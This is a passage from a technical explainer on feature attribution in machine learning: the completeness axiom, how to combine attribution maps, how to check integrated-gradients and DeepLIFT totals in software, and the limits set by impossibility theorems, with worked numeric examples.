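Suppose there are $m$ maps, and let $u = (u_1, \dots, u_m)$ be the scores they give one feature. In the example, the first feature has $u = (4, 0)$. A feature-by-feature rule is a function $h$ that turns this list into one score. Assume that $h$ is continuous and the same for every feature, and that there are at least three features. We want the combined map to sum to $T$ whenever all $m$ maps do, for every $T$.

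Three choices of maps with a total of zero are enough to determine the form of $h$:

- Every feature scores zero in every map. The combined scores must sum to zero, so $h(0) = 0$.
- One feature has the list $u$, another has $-u$, and the rest have zeros. This gives $h(-u) = -h(u)$.
- Three features have $u$, $v$ and $-u-v$. This gives $h(u) + h(v) = h(u + v)$.

The last line is Cauchy's functional equation, whose only continuous solutions are linear: $h(u) = w_1u_1 + \dots + w_mu_m$. Suppose one feature has attribution $T$ in every map and the others have zero. The combined total is then $T(w_1 + \dots + w_m)$, which must equal $T$, so the weights sum to one.

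The weights can be negative. Twice the first map minus the second is $(8, 0, -5)$, which also sums to 3.

With only two features, the third choice isn't available and other rules preserve completeness. One is the feature-wise median, which *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) discusses alongside the mean. If three maps each sum to $T$ and give the first feature scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$, the second feature's scores are $T-a$, $T-b$ and $T-c$, so the two medians sum to $T$. With three features, the medians can fail to sum to the total. The maps $(3,0,0)$, $(0,3,0)$ and $(0,0,3)$ all sum to 3, but their median is zero everywhere.

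The theorem comes from research on how experts can agree on dividing a fixed sum. *Allocation Aggregation for a Finite Valuation Domain* (Wagner, 2009) traces it to a 1981 book by Lehrer and Wagner, and *Continuous Classification Aggregation* (Meng, 2025) extends it to infinitely many people. When the total is fixed in advance, the theorem needs another condition. Otherwise, a rule could ignore the maps and, for example, always split a total of 3 equally among three features. Meng requires the rule to give zero to anything that everyone gives zero.

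Rounding makes the problem harder. Suppose all scores must be nonnegative whole percentages that sum to 100. Wagner and Shattuck (2012) prove in *An impossibility theorem for allocation aggregation* that with three or more features, a rule that combines scores feature by feature must either always copy the same input map or return a fixed answer regardless of the inputs. Averaging fails, for example, because the average of 30 and 31 is 30.5.

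A rule can avoid these limits if each combined score may depend on all the features. For example, multiplying the maximum map by 3/7 makes it sum to 3. But making the minimum map sum to 3 requires multiplying it by −3, which gives $(0, -3, 6)$ and reverses the sign of every nonzero score. Rescaling can't make the product map sum to 3, because that map sums to zero.

### Maps from different methods

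Maps from different methods are often in different units, so researchers rescale them before averaging. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) uses weights that sum to one, but first normalises every map to lie between 0 and 1. After this step, the attributions no longer sum to the change in the model's output, and the ranking in the averaged map can change too. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two example maps become $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0.5)$. Their mean is $(0.5, 0.75, 0.25)$, which ranks the second feature highest, whereas the mean of the original maps ranked the first feature highest.

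Decker and colleagues choose the weights separately for each image. They minimise either how much the map changes under small changes to the image (its sensitivity) or how badly the scores predict the effect of altering pixels (its infidelity). For an image classifier called ResNet18, with lower numbers better:

| | Sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.483 | 2.916 |
| Plain mean | 0.529 | 2.928 |
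| Weights chosen for that measure | 0.410 | 2.595 |

The plain mean did worse than the best single method on both measures. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the error of the mean is no larger than the average error of the methods, which is weaker than their claim that averaging does better than using one method alone. If one map is right and another is wrong, their average is less accurate than the right map.

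If several complete maps share a total and nobody rescales them, any weights that sum to one preserve that total. An analyst could therefore optimise the weights for each image without losing completeness.

Other rules penalise disagreement between maps. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) combines DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, and penalises features whose scores have different signs. In the example, this would affect the third feature, which scores −2 in one map and 1 in the other. The penalty helps readers spot unstable scores, but the combined scores are no longer guaranteed to sum to the change in the model's output.

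### The combination has to match the model

Maps for an ensemble explain different models, so they usually have different totals. The right way to combine them depends on how the ensemble combines its outputs. If the ensemble computes $F = \sum_k w_k f_k$ and all the maps use the same reference, the same weighted sum of maps has the total

$$\sum_k w_k\bigl(f_k(x) - f_k(x')\bigr) = F(x) - F(x').$$

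The weights used to combine maps needn't always sum to one. If a model adds up the outputs of 100 trees, we should add the 100 maps rather than average them. To explain why a classifier scored "cat" above "dog", we can subtract the dog map from the cat map, which explains the change in the difference between the two scores.

Completeness guarantees only that the combined map has the correct total. For the map to match the one the method would give for $F$ itself, the method must also be linear. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley are both linear. Michiels and colleagues prove linearity for their causal version only under conditions on the causal graph and on the models that estimate the causal effects.

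The maps must also be computed for the quantity that the ensemble averages. Suppose two members' logits go from 0 to 4 and from 0 to −1. The mean of their logit maps sums to 1.5. If the ensemble averages probabilities instead, its output rises only from 0.5 to about 0.63, so completeness requires averaging the members' probability maps.

When models are combined by majority vote, no fixed weights make the combined attribution map complete in every case. Suppose three members each vote 0 or 1, and all vote 0 at the reference. If any two switch to 1, the result changes by 1, so each pair of weights must sum to 1 and every weight must be ½. If all three switch, the result still changes by 1, but the weighted maps sum to 1.5.

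A maximum has a similar problem. Suppose one member rises from 0 to 3 with the map $(4, 1, -2)$, and another stays at 2 with the map $(0, 1, -1)$. The maximum rises from 2 to 3, a change of 1. The map of the member with the larger final output sums to 3, the mean of the maps sums to 1.5, and their element-wise maximum sums to 4. This can be solved by treating the maximum as part of the model and using a merge rule like those for branches inside a network. The straight-path rule gives the maps weights of ⅓ and ⅔, and the result, $(\tfrac43, 1, -\tfrac43)$, sums to 1. These weights depend on the outputs, so they vary with the input.

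### Several references

Maps computed along different paths between the same two points have the same sum, so any weighted average of them has that sum too. Shapley values are one such average, taken over the orders in which features are added. Maps computed from different references usually have different sums, and their mean sums to $f(x)$ minus the mean of the reference outputs.

Averaging the reference inputs first usually gives a different total, because the output at the average input can differ from the average output, as it does in the small ReLU network.

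In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) argues that an explanation should start from a neutral prediction, which for regression is the mean outcome. Many different inputs can produce that prediction, so he averages attributions over real data points whose predictions are close to it, weighting these references so that their mean prediction is exactly neutral. Any set of references with this mean gives the same total attribution, so the choice of set only affects how that total is divided among the features.

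Expected gradients is a common method that uses the whole data set as references. Its attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the model's average output, which is also neutral if the model's predictions are right on average. To save time, programs often repeatedly sample a random reference and a random point on the line from it to the input. This gives the right total on average, but the total from a finite sample can be off.

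Averaging over more references can make a map depend less on any one of them. *Tutorial A3* for tangermeme, a software package for DNA models, uses shuffled copies of the sequence as the references for DeepLIFT. With one shuffle, some letters inside a binding pattern score zero only because the shuffled copy has the same letter in that position. With more shuffles, these zeros average out, and two copies of the same pattern get increasingly similar scores. The tutorial also tells users to keep the same shuffles when they compare maps for different outputs, since otherwise part of the difference would come from the references.

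### From embedding dimensions to words

The vectors that language models use for words, called embeddings, often have hundreds of dimensions. Many methods score every dimension, and the user then has to reduce these scores to one per word. Suppose two words have three dimensions each, with the scores from the first example:

| Reduction | Word A: (4, 1, −2) | Word B: (0, 2, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
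| Sum | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| L2 norm | 4.58 | 2.24 | 6.82 |
| Variance | 6 | 0.67 | 6.67 |

Only the sum preserves the total change of 6. The mean divides the sum by the number of dimensions, which doesn't affect the ranking. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, ignores signs and puts word A ahead.

The L2 norm also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a word's embedding moves by $(1, 1)$ from its reference, and the gradient is $(1, -1)$ along the whole path. The two dimensions' attributions are 1 and −1, so their sum is 0 and their L2 norm is 1.41. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same move becomes $(1.41, 0)$ and the gradient becomes $(0, -1.41)$. Both attributions are now 0, so the norm is 0 too. The sum is 0 in both cases, which is correct because the move doesn't change the output.

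Even so, the L2 norm did much better in some of the tests in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022). The tests used models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One test measured how well the scores for an English sentence correlated with those for its translations, and another measured how well the scores matched the words that people had highlighted as important.

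| | Translations: mean | Translations: L2 | Highlights: mean | Highlights: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The translation test is weak evidence that L2 explains the decision better, because the L2 norm of a layer's activations scored 0.70 on it, almost as high as the best method, even though that norm doesn't depend on the output being explained. The norm scored only 0.44 on the highlights. Tests that erased words gave mixed results. With integrated gradients of the model's loss, removing the top-ranked words lowered the predicted probability more with L2 (by 0.316, against 0.293 for the mean), but keeping only the top-ranked words lowered it less with the mean (by 0.231, against 0.280 for L2).

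Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, face a similar choice when the model's output is an embedding. They make a map for each of the embedding's hundreds or thousands of units, then combine the maps. A location that scores $(-1, 1, 0, 0)$ across four units has a mean of 0, the same as a location that affects none of them. Taking absolute values avoids this cancellation but gives dense maps. Using the variance gives sparser maps, but a location that scores 1 for every unit has a variance of 0.

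Bertolini and colleagues recommend different rules for different purposes. Absolute values help find what the embedding misses, and combining them with variance shows what dominates it. They suggest taking the mean when signs matter or when a later model will use the embedding. If that model is linear, its weights give the exact combination.

### From single predictions to a data set

Averaging signed maps over a data set gives a map that sums to the mean output minus the reference output. If the data set also supplies the references, every feature's average under integrated gradients is zero, so the averaged map is uninformative. The attributions cancel because every pair of points appears in both directions, and integrated gradients in one direction are the exact negative of those in the other.

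Many analysts average absolute values instead, which shows how strongly each feature affects the output, but the results no longer sum to the change in output. Hentschel points out that it then matters whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging over references. If a feature scores 2 with one reference and −2 with another, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 2.

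*Integrated Gradient Correlation* keeps a total by weighting each map before averaging. Let $a_j(x)$ be feature $j$'s score for input $x$, and $y$ the true outcome, with mean $\mu_y$. The data set's score for feature $j$ is

$$c_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[a_j(x)\,(y - \mu_y)\bigr]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_y},$$

where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the predictions and the outcomes. By completeness, the scores $a_j(x)$ sum to $f(x)$ minus the mean reference output. That mean is a constant, so it drops out when we multiply by $y - \mu_y$, which averages zero. What remains is the formula for the correlation between predictions and outcomes, so the $c_j$ sum to that correlation. This requires the same set of references for every input. Shuffling each DNA sequence separately, for example, could break it.

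Suppose a data set has two examples, one with the map $(3, -1)$ and outcome 1, and the other with the map $(0, 0)$ and outcome 0. The predictions are 2 and 0, which correlate perfectly with the outcomes. The scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1. A single score can thus exceed 1, the largest possible correlation.

In one application, a network estimated the contrast of a photograph from the brain activity of someone looking at it, with a correlation of 0.56. Because the scores add up, the researchers could sum them over whole brain regions. The first visual area, V1, had a strongly positive score, and the next three had negative ones. The researchers warn that the model wouldn't necessarily do better without those three areas, because they may correct overestimates based on V1. The method suits brain scans because each position always represents the same area, but it wouldn't suit photographs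 of cats, since a cat can be anywhere in the picture.

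## How can a user check the total, and what does a gap reveal?

The proofs that a method is complete assume exact integrals and software that applies the right rule to every operation. Real programs can fall short on both counts, but anyone can test the result:

1. Run the model on the input and on the reference, and subtract the second output from the first. This is the total change.
2. Add up the attributions.
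3. Subtract the total change from that sum. This is the completeness gap.
4. Divide the size of the gap by the size of the total change.

Suppose a program returns attributions of 9.1 and −2 for the linear model $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$, whose output rises from 6 to 13. The attributions sum to 7.1, but the output changed by 7, so the gap is 0.1, or 1.4% of the change.

If the method is complete by design, a gap means the calculation contains an error or an approximation. But for gradient × input, a gap is normal. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the split is right. For the product $x_1x_2$, the scores $(17, -16)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ both pass the check.

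The gap as a percentage of the total change is misleading when that change is close to zero. If two predictions each have a gap of 0.05 but their total changes are 10 and 0.01, the percentages are 0.5% and 500%, which average about 250%. Michiels and colleagues avoid this by dividing the sum of the absolute gaps by the sum of the absolute total changes, which gives about 1% here. Predictions with large changes dominate that figure, so the absolute gaps are worth reporting too.

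### Too few steps

Suppose a program approximates the integral in integrated gradients by taking $n$ equal steps from the reference to the input and averaging the gradients at the ends of the steps. For the product and the small ReLU network, where the correct sum is 1, it gets:

| Steps | Product: sum | Gap | Small network: sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
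| 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

With one step, the method is gradient × input. The small network does worse with four steps than with three because one of the four points falls exactly on the kink, where software usually sets the ReLU's derivative to zero. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step instead makes a single step exact for the product and any even number of steps exact for the small network.

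*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a bound for the end-of-step rule. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the straight path has length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, then with $m$ steps

$$|\text{gap}| \le \frac{L\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2m}.$$

For the product, $L = 1$ and $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 = 2$, so the bound is $1/m$, which equals the gap in the table. The bound doesn't apply to the small network because its gradient jumps at the kink. For most real models nobody knows $L$, so users have to measure the gap.

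One way around the problem is to design the model so that a known number of points is enough. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ReLUs in a graph network with quadratic functions. Each of the network's $L$ blocks can at most double the degree of the polynomial, so the output has degree at most $2^L$ and its gradient along the path has degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature places and weights its $m$ points so that it integrates polynomials of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. A network with three blocks therefore needs only four points, and each further block doubles the number.

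LayerNorm is much harder. Mehri and colleagues prove that with a zero reference and any fixed number of steps, the integrated gradients estimate for LayerNorm goes to zero as its small constant $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The reason is that LayerNorm's output hardly depends on the scale of its input, so nearly all of the change happens right next to the reference. Suppose the inputs go from $(0, 0)$ to $(-1, 1)$. After a fraction $t$ of the path, the second output is

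$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, 95% of the output's change happens in the first 1% of the path. With 50 steps, the first point is 2% of the way along, and the scores sum to about 0.03 instead of 1. With 100 steps they sum to about 0.11, and with 1,000 steps to about 0.84. For any of these step counts, a smaller $\varepsilon$ would move the sum towards zero. Mehri and colleagues blame this instability for the gaps they measured for integrated gradients on vision transformers.

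Many models need far fewer steps. *GNN-VIEW* tested a weather model on the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, and four steps recovered a median of 96% of the total change. Some gaps still exceeded the 5% limit that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, so the paper recommends eight steps for users with a graphics processor. For two forecasts during Hurricane Laura, four steps recovered 99.4% and 98.8%, and 64 steps recovered 99.99%.

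The total can be accurate before the individual scores are, because their errors can cancel. Take $x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_3$, with all three features going from 0 to 1. One step gives $(2, -2, 1)$, while the correct scores are $(1, -1, 1)$. Both sum to 1. *GNN-VIEW* therefore also doubles the number of steps and measures how well the new map correlates with the old one. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) makes a similar check on 16,384 routes through a network. The total was within 1% at eight steps, but the paper also compares each image's top-ranked routes with those from 512 steps. At 64 steps, the overlap was above 90% for the vast majority of images.

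Neither test replaces the other. In the LayerNorm example, the two inputs get equal scores at both 50 and 100 steps, so the ranking looks stable even though most of the total is missing.

### Operations that the software misses

Libraries for PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks, usually run DeepLIFT as backpropagation with different slopes. They therefore have to identify each nonlinear operation, typically from a list of layer types, and a nonlinear layer that isn't on the list keeps its ordinary gradient. If a library didn't list the ReLU in the small network, it would use a slope of 0 instead of ½, both inputs would score 0, and the gap would be −1.

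tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows this happening in a model that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. One of the model's outputs is a profile over 1,000 positions. A custom layer turns the profile into a single number by multiplying each logit by its softmax probability and adding the products. The library didn't know this layer, and over 20 references the gaps ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. Once the tutorial's author registered the multiplication step as nonlinear, the gaps fell to about 0.0000001.

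The faulty map looked plausible. It highlighted AGATAAG, a binding pattern the model does respond to, but its scores were too high. It also highlighted a shorter pattern, GATAA, which produced hardly any peak in the predicted profile, but the corrected map didn't. A user who looked only at the faulty map would have overestimated the predicted binding.

tangermeme prints a warning when the gap is large. Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch, gave the same faulty scores without one in the version that the tutorial tested. To register the layer, the author had to edit a dictionary inside Captum's code.

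Captum's older mechanism works only on layers, so it doesn't cover an exponential computed by calling a function such as `torch.exp(x)`. Its 2026 code covers more cases by replacing many such functions with its own versions, including exponentials, squares, common activations, products, quotients, maxima and matrix multiplication. It uses the midpoint rule for a product of two changing values and breaks a softmax into simpler steps that already have rules. A function without a rule still gets its ordinary gradient, so checking the total remains necessary.

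### False alarms and rounding

An error in the check can produce a gap even when the attributions are correct. For another output of the GATA2 model, Captum reported gaps between −2.3 and −3.8, although the underlying scores summed to the total change within about 0.0000002. The user had supplied a function that adjusts the scores for the fact that each DNA position holds exactly one letter, and Captum applied it before calculating the gap. Averaging multipliers over references causes a similar problem, because each reference differs from the input in its own way. The gap should therefore be calculated separately for each reference, before any further processing.

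Rounding leaves small gaps even when everything is correct. In tangermeme's tests, they were below 0.0000002 on an ordinary processor and reached about 0.0001 on a graphics processor. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers reduced both to less than $10^{-15}$. The tutorial's rule of thumb is that a layer without a rule routinely produces gaps above 0.01, while rounding usually produces gaps of 0.001 or less. These thresholds are in the units of the model's output, so they may not suit other models. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit is a more general test, because it shrinks a gap caused by rounding but not one caused by a missing rule.

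### Dividing by almost nothing

When a unit's input has barely changed, both libraries use the ordinary gradient instead of the Rescale rule's ratio of changes. tangermeme does this for changes below 0.000001. For a ReLU, the resulting error in the unit's change is no larger than that threshold, so it rarely matters for the total.

Whether a ReLU is on can change how the attribution is split between inputs without changing the gap. Suppose two inputs contribute changes of 10 and −10 to a ReLU, so its total input stays the same. If the ReLU is on, its gradient is 1 and the inputs get attributions of 10 and −10. If it is off, both get 0. The gap is zero in both cases because the attributions sum to zero and the ReLU's output doesn't change.

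The early DeepLIFT rule for maxima divides by zero if the input that ends up largest hasn't changed. Captum's rule for max-pooling credits a rise in the maximum to the input that is largest at the end, and a fall to the input that was largest at the reference. The credited input must have changed, so the division always works. In the earlier example, where $a$ stays at 3 and $b$ falls from 5 to 1, $b$ gets the full change of −2, with a multiplier of ½.

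### Explaining the wrong output

A large gap that doesn't shrink with more steps may mean the user compared the attributions with the wrong output. Suppose a binary classifier's logit rises from 0 to 4, which raises its probability from 0.5 to about 0.98. Attributions for the logit should sum to 4, but a user who checks them against the change in probability will find a gap of about 3.5, or 730% of that change.

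The opposite mistake, forgetting to remove a model's final softmax, leaves no gap because the program attributes the probability and the check also compares the scores with the probability. The scores therefore explain the probability rather than the quantity the user had in mind. The guarantee of Feng and colleagues also no longer holds, because a softmax isn't a polynomial.

### What to report

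Michiels and colleagues report the gap well for their causal version of integrated gradients. The gaps of up to 0.2% mentioned earlier are pooled figures, calculated with 100 steps on synthetic data sets with 100 to 1,000 features. The researchers also give the spread over random seeds, plot the absolute gaps for individual predictions, and state that they didn't rescale any scores. They explain that the gap exists because their method approximates both the integral and how each feature moves once the influence of its causes is removed. Doubling the number of steps roughly halved the gap, as it should if approximation is the cause.

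For ordinary integrated gradients, the pooled gaps on the same data were less than 0.00001%. This comparison favors the ordinary method because the model was linear, so a single step would have been exact. On real gene-expression data with a neural network, the median absolute gap was 0.0033 for the ordinary method and 0.068 for the causal one. Michiels and colleagues gave no percentages for these gaps because total changes near zero were common. They argue that gaps of this size are unlikely to affect their results, which depend only on how the features rank. Comparing the rankings at two step counts would test this.

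The step count may vary within a calculation. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a language model, used 512 points for 123 references and 2,048 for the other five. That is 28% of the points needed to use 2,048 throughout. According to the paper, this figure excludes earlier runs and checks, and the accuracy of the uniform version is unknown because it was never run.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Several items cover what a reader needs in order to repeat the check:

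- the exact output explained, such as a logit or a probability
- the reference, or the distribution of references
- the path and the number of steps, or the sampling method
- the axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't
- the approximation error, with random seeds where they apply
- any clipping, normalising or taking of absolute values before display

The other items include tests of whether the scores depend on what the model has learned and whether they predict its behaviour. A program can fail the completeness check even when the method it implements is complete, as happened with the GATA2 model. Sarpong and Commey call the check "trivial" for methods that satisfy completeness as an axiom, which is true only of the mathematics.

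One worked example uses a blurred reference and 200 steps to attribute an image classifier's logit. Its reported integration error is below 1% relative to a run with 2,000 steps. Comparing the two runs can catch errors in individual scores that cancel in the total. But if the software handled an operation wrongly, both runs would contain the same mistake and could still agree, so a study should also report the completeness gap.

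## Does adding up make an attribution right?

A completeness gap of zero shows only that the scores sum to the change in the model's output. An attribution map of a 224-by-224-pixel image has 50,176 scores, so this one equation leaves 50,175 of them free to take any value. There are still good reasons to want completeness.

Completeness fixes the scale of the scores. If we double every score, a method that satisfies Dummy, linearity and symmetry still satisfies them, but it no longer satisfies completeness. Completeness also prevents a method from leaving out part of the change, as the gradient does in the small ReLU network. And it lets users check whether the scores add up to the change in output, which is how the faulty map of the GATA2 model was found.

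### Any map can have the right total

Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, in *Soft Local Completeness*, a paper from the 2025 computer-vision conference ICCV, point out how easy it is to force the total. Multiply every score by the total change and divide by the scores' current sum. This works for any map whose sum isn't zero, even a flat one that gives every pixel the same score. In the purchasing example, where expenditure rose by 86, it gives:

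| | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive scores | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Naive scores, rescaled | 11.86 | 54.37 | 19.77 | 86 |
| Flat map, rescaled | 28.67 | 28.67 | 28.67 | 86 |
| Baseline Shapley | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |

Rescaling doesn't correct a wrong ranking. Grad-CAM's scores of $(1, 3)$ become $(0.5, 1.5)$ when rescaled to sum to the class score of 2, and the cell that has no effect still ranks first. Rescaling also makes the completeness check useless, because the gap is then zero whatever errors the calculation contained.

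The other axioms rule out these maps. The flat map violates Dummy whenever the model ignores a feature. Rescaled gradient × input violates linearity. For $x_1^2 + x_2$, with both features going from 0 to 1, it rescales the raw scores $(2, 1)$ to $(\tfrac43, \tfrac23)$, but rescaling each term's scores separately and adding the results gives $(1, 1)$. Completeness restricts attributions much more when combined with other axioms than it does alone.

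Weiss Haddad and colleagues also argue that completeness isn't necessary, because methods such as Grad-CAM do well in tests without satisfying it. Most of those tests remove or restore pixels in order of their scores, so the results depend only on the ranking, not on whether the scores add up to the correct total. These results support the narrower claim that a method can rank pixels well without completeness.

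### A fixed total makes features share

In Shrikumar and colleagues' sigmoid example, a feature's score drops from about 0.5 to 0.25 although its value doubles, because it now shares a rise in output of at most 0.5 with a second feature. Ten such features would get 0.05 each. Any complete method that treats interchangeable features equally, not just DeepLIFT, has to shrink their scores this way.

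Explaining the logit instead avoids saturation at the last step, but units deep inside a network can also saturate. In the small ReLU network, the first input scores 1 at $(1, 0)$ and only ½ at $(1, 1)$, and there is no earlier output to explain instead. Shrikumar and colleagues saw the same effect in their DNA test. When a sequence contained several copies of the TAL1 pattern, they shared the credit, so the scores fell into tiers according to the number of copies. Someone comparing two sequences could conclude that the pattern mattered less in the one with more copies.

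Sharing the total among the features is a reasonable way to describe it, but it doesn't show what would happen if one feature changed. At $(1, 1)$, resetting an input that scores ½ leaves the output unchanged.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

People often use scores for that kind of prediction. Liu and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules of cancer trials, and concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferences like this can fail for every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

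Their version of linearity concerns models that are sums of one-feature functions. Each feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Completeness then fixes that score as the function's value at the input minus its value at the reference (or its average over several references). Here are three such functions, with $x$ going from 0 to 1:

| Function | As $x$ rises near 1, the output | Score |
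|---|---|---|
| A: $x$ | rises | 1 |
| B: $3x$ up to ½, then $2 - x$ | falls | 1 |
| C: $3 - 5x$ up to ½, then $x$ | rises | −2 |

A and B have the same score but move in opposite directions. A and C are identical from ½ onwards, but their scores have opposite signs. A score of zero can also be misleading, since $x(1 - x)$ has a score of 0 but falls as $x$ rises past 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that behaves that way and for which the feature receives that score. The proof keeps the chosen behaviour near the input and changes the function elsewhere, using linear pieces, so that its output at the references produces the chosen score. The proof requires some of the references to lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of possible models to include these modified functions.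 ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second requirement, but linear models don't.

Suppose someone has to decide from the attributions alone whether the output rises or falls with $x$. A and B produce identical attributions, since any other features are unused and score zero. If this person answers "falls" with probability $p$, they are right about B with probability $p$ and about A with probability $1 - p$. Their worst-case success rates on models whose output rises with $x$ and on those whose output falls therefore sum to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

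This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might rarely resemble A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. One is a calculation for the simple models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from the standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time if the average of $x^n$ over the references is between ½ and 1. That condition isn't enough. For $n = 2$, equally likely references of −0.8 and 0.8 give a disagreement rate of about 31%, but a single reference of 0.8, which also satisfies the condition, gives about 2%. The claim holds if the references also average zero.

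The other evidence is experimental. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per data set, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature raised the output and, separately, whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model near the input) did much better on some of the tables. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

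The first task put integrated gradients at an unnecessary disadvantage, because the prediction used the score without dividing it by the feature's change. If $f = 3x$ and $x$ goes from 0 to −1, the score is −3, although raising $x$ raises the output. When the reference is the mean of the data, many features are below it, and their scores flip sign in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues also tried each feature's minimum as the reference, which avoids the flip, and integrated gradients generally did better. This does not affect the theorem, because it covers every way of using the scores.

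Users can answer local questions more directly. If the change is small, the gradient is enough, though how small it must be depends on the model. For larger changes, the user can run the model on many nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can show, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether 5% changes to ten features move the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of features.

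Arora and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply to their learned rankings, whose sum is arbitrary. They put more weight on a second point, that users choose the loss the ranking optimises, which makes theirs the kind of method Bilodeau and colleagues call for. The evidence for a ranking's accuracy is its benchmark score, since a ranking can fall outside the theorem and still be inaccurate.

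### Where the change came from and what to change next

Completeness also conflicts with a natural idea of a local explanation. A ReLU network applies a single linear function throughout each of many input regions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call an attribution map weakly dependent on the input if it stays the same throughout each region. The gradient has this property. A map whose scores sum to the total change in output can't have it unless the output is constant within each region, because the sum must change whenever the output does.

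Srinivas and Fleuret prove more than this, because their definition of completeness is looser. They only require that some formula can recover the output from the map and the input together. For a ReLU network without biases, the gradient passes, since multiplying it by the input and summing gives the output. With biases, each region has $n$ weights and a constant, which makes $n + 1$ numbers, while the map has only $n$. Different linear functions then have to share a map, and no formula can recover both of their outputs from it. (Strictly, this counting argument also requires the map to vary continuously with the weights. Otherwise a map could hide two numbers in one by interleaving their digits.)

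They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when neither feature is above 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are. With a zero reference, integrated gradients gives:

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs, the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, so Srinivas and Fleuret find the first two rows counter-intuitive. But the scores cover the whole path from zero to the input. On the path to 1.5, $x_2$ has the larger effect for the first two-thirds, up to 1, and it does produce more of the output at 1.5.

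Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show that the gradient and the attributions answer different questions. An investor puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another, and the capital in ten years will be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. The attributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first. Both answers are correct, even though they rank the investments in opposite orders.

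Srinivas and Fleuret's solution, FullGrad, also scores the biases, which makes the list of scores long enough to hold all the numbers. For display, however, they take absolute values and rescale each part before adding the parts, so the picture users see no longer sums to the output. On vision transformers, leaving out the bias scores hardly changed the rankings.

### How much choice the axioms leave

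Taimeskhanov and Garreau make nearly the opposite complaint, that completeness, Sensitivity and linearity together are too restrictive because they force every method to resemble gradient × input.

Their proof replaces the model with its tangent at some point $x_0$. The tangent is linear, so the three axioms allow only one attribution for it: each feature's slope times its change. By linearity, the model's own scores are these plus the scores of $R$, which is whatever the tangent leaves out:

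$$a_i(f) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_0) + a_i(R).$$

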